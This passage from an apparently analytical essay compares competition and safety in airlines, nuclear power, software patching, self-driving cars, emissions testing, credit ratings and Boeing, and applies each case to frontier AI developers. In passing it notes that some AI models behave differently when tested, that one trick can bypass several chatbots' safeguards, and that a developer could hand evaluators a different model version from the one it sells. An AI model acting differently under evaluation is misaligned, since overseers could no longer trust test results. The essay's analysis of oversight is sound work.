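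A later study complicates the link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, the university reports. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. This may be because small savings are most tempting when they decide whether a company reaches its target. If so, regulators should watch companies that are nearly meeting their goals as well as those in obvious trouble.

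A company like Anthropic can lose money without being in financial distress, because it can still have plenty of cash. A small developer that needs its next model to succeed before its money runs out is more like Rose's struggling airlines. The largest startups could quickly end up in the same position if sales fell, while Alphabet and Meta could keep paying for tests from their advertising income, so having an older business should help here. Madsen's result is also a reason to worry about funding tied to revenue targets, such as Google's funding for Anthropic.

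### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This removes the effect of national trends, such as better technology. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, which usually mean something has gone wrong. Their workers also received less radiation. Hausman notes that the estimates are imprecise because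 such events are rare.

The new owners also ran the plants more. In separate research, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Running plants more creates more opportunities for accidents, which makes the improvement in safety more impressive.

Hausman argues that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever the plant stops. A safety incident can cause a long shutdown, so the new owners had a financial reason to maintain their plants well, while a utility that could pass its costs on to customers would lose less from a shutdown.

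This result is evidence that competition doesn't always weaken safety, but it depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. American inspectors can close an unsafe reactor, and Hausman doubts that the result would hold without them. No American regulator has a comparable general power over frontier models. The incentives also differ, because a plant owner profits by keeping an old reactor running smoothly for decades, whereas an AI developer has to replace its best model every few months. The threat of a shutdown might make the developer careful with a model it already sells, but competition would still push it to release the next one early.

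Hausman could measure only smaller events that probably accompany the risk of a meltdown, not the risk itself. Owners also have limited liability for a catastrophe, so their interest in safety isn't enough. An owner about to close a plant has even less reason to pay for repairs. The same warnings apply to AI, and nobody knows which small AI incidents predict a large one.

### When customers can judge safety

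Competition should improve safety most easily when customers care about safety and can tell which products are safer, but often they can't tell. Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably their most important quality. Passengers can easily compare fares and legroom but have no practical way to compare maintenance.

Software buyers can see how long a company takes to fix a known security flaw, and the same flaw often affects products from several companies. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used data from 2000 to 2003 to compare how quickly companies released a patch depending on how many others shared the flaw.

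*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimated that companies patched a software flaw 52 days sooner on average when their direct competitors shared it, because customers could see who was slow. Companies patched 24 days sooner when the flaw affected products in other markets, since whoever releases the first patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Companies with larger sales were also faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% of extra sales. These figures come from an early version of the paper. The published article confirms both competitive effects, though its exact figures may differ.

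*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examined 586 flaws that web browser companies fixed between 2007 and 2016, and came to a different conclusion. The companies fixed flaws faster when fewer of them held most of the market. But the benefit shrank when one company dominated, and the dominant company was slower to fix flaws.

Jo's model suggests why. Browsers are free, so companies compete on quality and earn money from each user they attract, mainly through search advertising. Users divide themselves among the companies in proportion to how secure each browser is, except for loyal users who never switch. If *n* is the number of companies and *B* is the share of loyal users, each company chooses a level of security proportional to

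√((1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)) / *n*

In the model, a single company invests nothing, because its users have nowhere else to go. Investment per company is highest when there are two. It is 20% lower with five companies and 40% lower with ten, because each has a smaller share of the market to gain. If three-quarters of users are loyal, every company invests half as much. The model therefore implies that a few strong rivals are better than a monopoly or many competitors.

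Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software, most of it presumably sold for money, while Jo studied one free product with a few major suppliers. Both results may be right for the markets they cover. Both studies measure how quickly companies repair flaws, not how many flaws they prevent.

AI developers face similar pressure over faults that hurt their own customers. A business will notice if a model leaks its data or deletes its files, and it can switch to a competitor. The same trick may get past the safeguards on several companies' chatbots, so the first developer to block it puts pressure on the others. The pressure is much weaker when the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers, as when a model helps someone build a weapon. A patch also does little for a model whose weights are public, because people can keep using the old version.

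### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Like frontier AI, self-driving cars rely on machine learning and can hurt people who never chose to use them, and companies have raced to introduce them. The three best-known American programmes had very different results.

| Programme | Who was behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet, which began the project inside Google in 2009 | Runs driverless taxis in several cities |
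| Cruise | A startup founded in 2013 that General Motors bought in 2016 | Lost its California permits in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis in 2024 |
| Uber | A ride-hailing company that opened its self-driving unit in 2015 | A test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold the unit in 2020 |

Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crosswalks. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the person behind the wheel, who was looking at a phone. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The investigators also criticised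 Uber's safety culture.

In Cruise's worst accident, in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't clearly tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits three weeks after the accident. The company later admitted filing a false report. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on the taxis.

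Waymo moved more slowly. Google began testing in 2009, and Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury, and about 80% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. But in December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

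Even 127 million miles isn't enough to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would have caused only about one or two deaths over that distance. A much larger fleet would have to drive for years to measure the difference in death rates precisely. For frontier AI, the most serious accidents are rarer than fatal crashes and could be far more harmful, so waiting for a safety record isn't a practical way to compare developers.

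Incumbency can't explain why only Waymo succeeded, because all three programmes had an older or larger business behind them. Waymo's record is the best case for a patient, wealthy parent company, since Alphabet paid for more than a decade of testing before the service could earn much. But Cruise's parent, General Motors, was also old and rich and knew its regulators well, and Uber already had a large ride-hailing business when its car killed Herzberg. Pressure to expand explains the difference better. Cruise was adding cities quickly under ambitious revenue forecasts, and Uber, which was losing billions of dollars a year, expected driverless cars to transform its main business.

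Regulators had tools for self-driving cars that they lack for frontier models. Companies must report serious crashes to the federal government, Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, and California could take Cruise's cars off the road within weeks.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Inspectors can judge safety for customers who can't, unless the inspectors also need to please someone. New York licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions. The law forbids garages to pass a car that pollutes too much, but many drivers want them to. A garage that fails a car may lose the driver's repair work, which could be worth thousands of dollars over the years.

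*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 New York garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain it. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

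New garages became more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. They had few regular customers and a poor chance of surviving, and legal limits on the price of a test made it hard to attract drivers with a discount. Of the findings in these studies, this one supports the incumbency claim most directly. Customers in this market want the company to break the rules, and so do some AI users. Someone who wants sexualised images of a real person, or working malware, sees a refusal as a defect. A new developer with few users may be tempted to attract such people by refusing less.

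Competition also increased leniency most for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Mechanics could cheat on the tailpipe test used for older cars, for instance by testing a clean car in place of the dirty one, while newer cars had a computer that recorded faults. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. An AI developer could similarly give outside testers a different version of a model from the one it sells. A regulator could prevent this by checking that the two versions are identical.

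Carmakers have manipulated emissions tests too. Volkswagen installed software that detected a laboratory test and cut emissions until the test ended. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions on the road with how much competition each carmaker and car model faced, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. Some AI models also behave differently when tested, though nobody designed them to.

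But the carmakers were also dishonest when they competed less. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, but to make the fluid last until the annual service, the cars had to use less of it and so polluted more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for restricting competition over cleaner technology. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. Competing AI companies that meet to discuss safety could likewise agree to do less safety work.

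### Rating agencies paid by the companies they grade

The credit rating agencies that Cohere's chief executive cited charged investors for ratings until around 1970, when they began charging the issuers they rated. From 1975, American regulators used the recognised agencies' ratings to judge how much risk banks and brokers were taking, so investors needed those ratings whether or not they trusted them.

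Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 securities based on mortgages. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The rating agencies had built their reputations over most of a century, but each stood to lose fees immediately if it was strict.

Credit ratings rose and became less accurate when a third agency became a serious competitor to the first two, according to a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn that Bennett and colleagues report. Competition would be more likely to improve accuracy if investors chose and paid the agencies, though investors who had to hold highly rated debt might also prefer generous ratings.

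The comparison fits AI evaluators better than AI developers. These evaluators include the auditors that companies promised to hire under the 2026 White House accord. If the government recognised only a few auditors, they might gain the same protected position the rating agencies had. If it recognised dozens, they might compete to please developers, as the New York garages competed to please drivers.

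In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have an independent board, rather than issuers, choose which agencies rate complex securities. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the financial regulator never adopted it. Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators at random has the same aim. Random assignment would be easier to introduce now than after a few auditing companies had grown rich from choosing their own clients.

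### Boeing and the regulator that relied on it

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, even though Boeing had nearly every advantage that people attribute to incumbents. It had built aircraft for a century, had worked with its regulator for decades and stood to lose billions of dollars from an accident.

The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, which gave a false reading in both crashes. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

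The market had only two large suppliers, but each knew what the other was about to sell, and they competed as fiercely as ten companies might have. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its rival aircraft in 2010. Boeing launched the MAX the next year, when American Airlines, a major customer, was about to order from Airbus. Boeing also promised airlines that their 737 pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that proved wrong, which gave Boeing a reason to play down any new system that pilots might need to practise with.

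The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. These employees knew the design far better than the agency's staff, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. During development, Boeing made the MCAS flight-control software about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

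Even after the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers hadn't replaced four bolts. Airline travel remained very safe over the same period, and most aircraft that Boeing and the FAA approved in this way have good records. One manufacturer's failures can't show that a startup would have done better, but they do show that wealth, experience and fear of loss may not be enough to ensure safety when the company also controls much of the inspection.

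AI regulators could become even more dependent on the companies they oversee than the FAA was. The FAA had decades of crash investigations and established engineering standards, while government AI testers have few past accidents to study and are still working out which tests are reliable. Developers also employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. Zuckerberg has offered Meta's technical staff to help officials examine models. Their knowledge would be useful, but relying on it could recreate the FAA's problem if the government had no experts of its own to check their answers.
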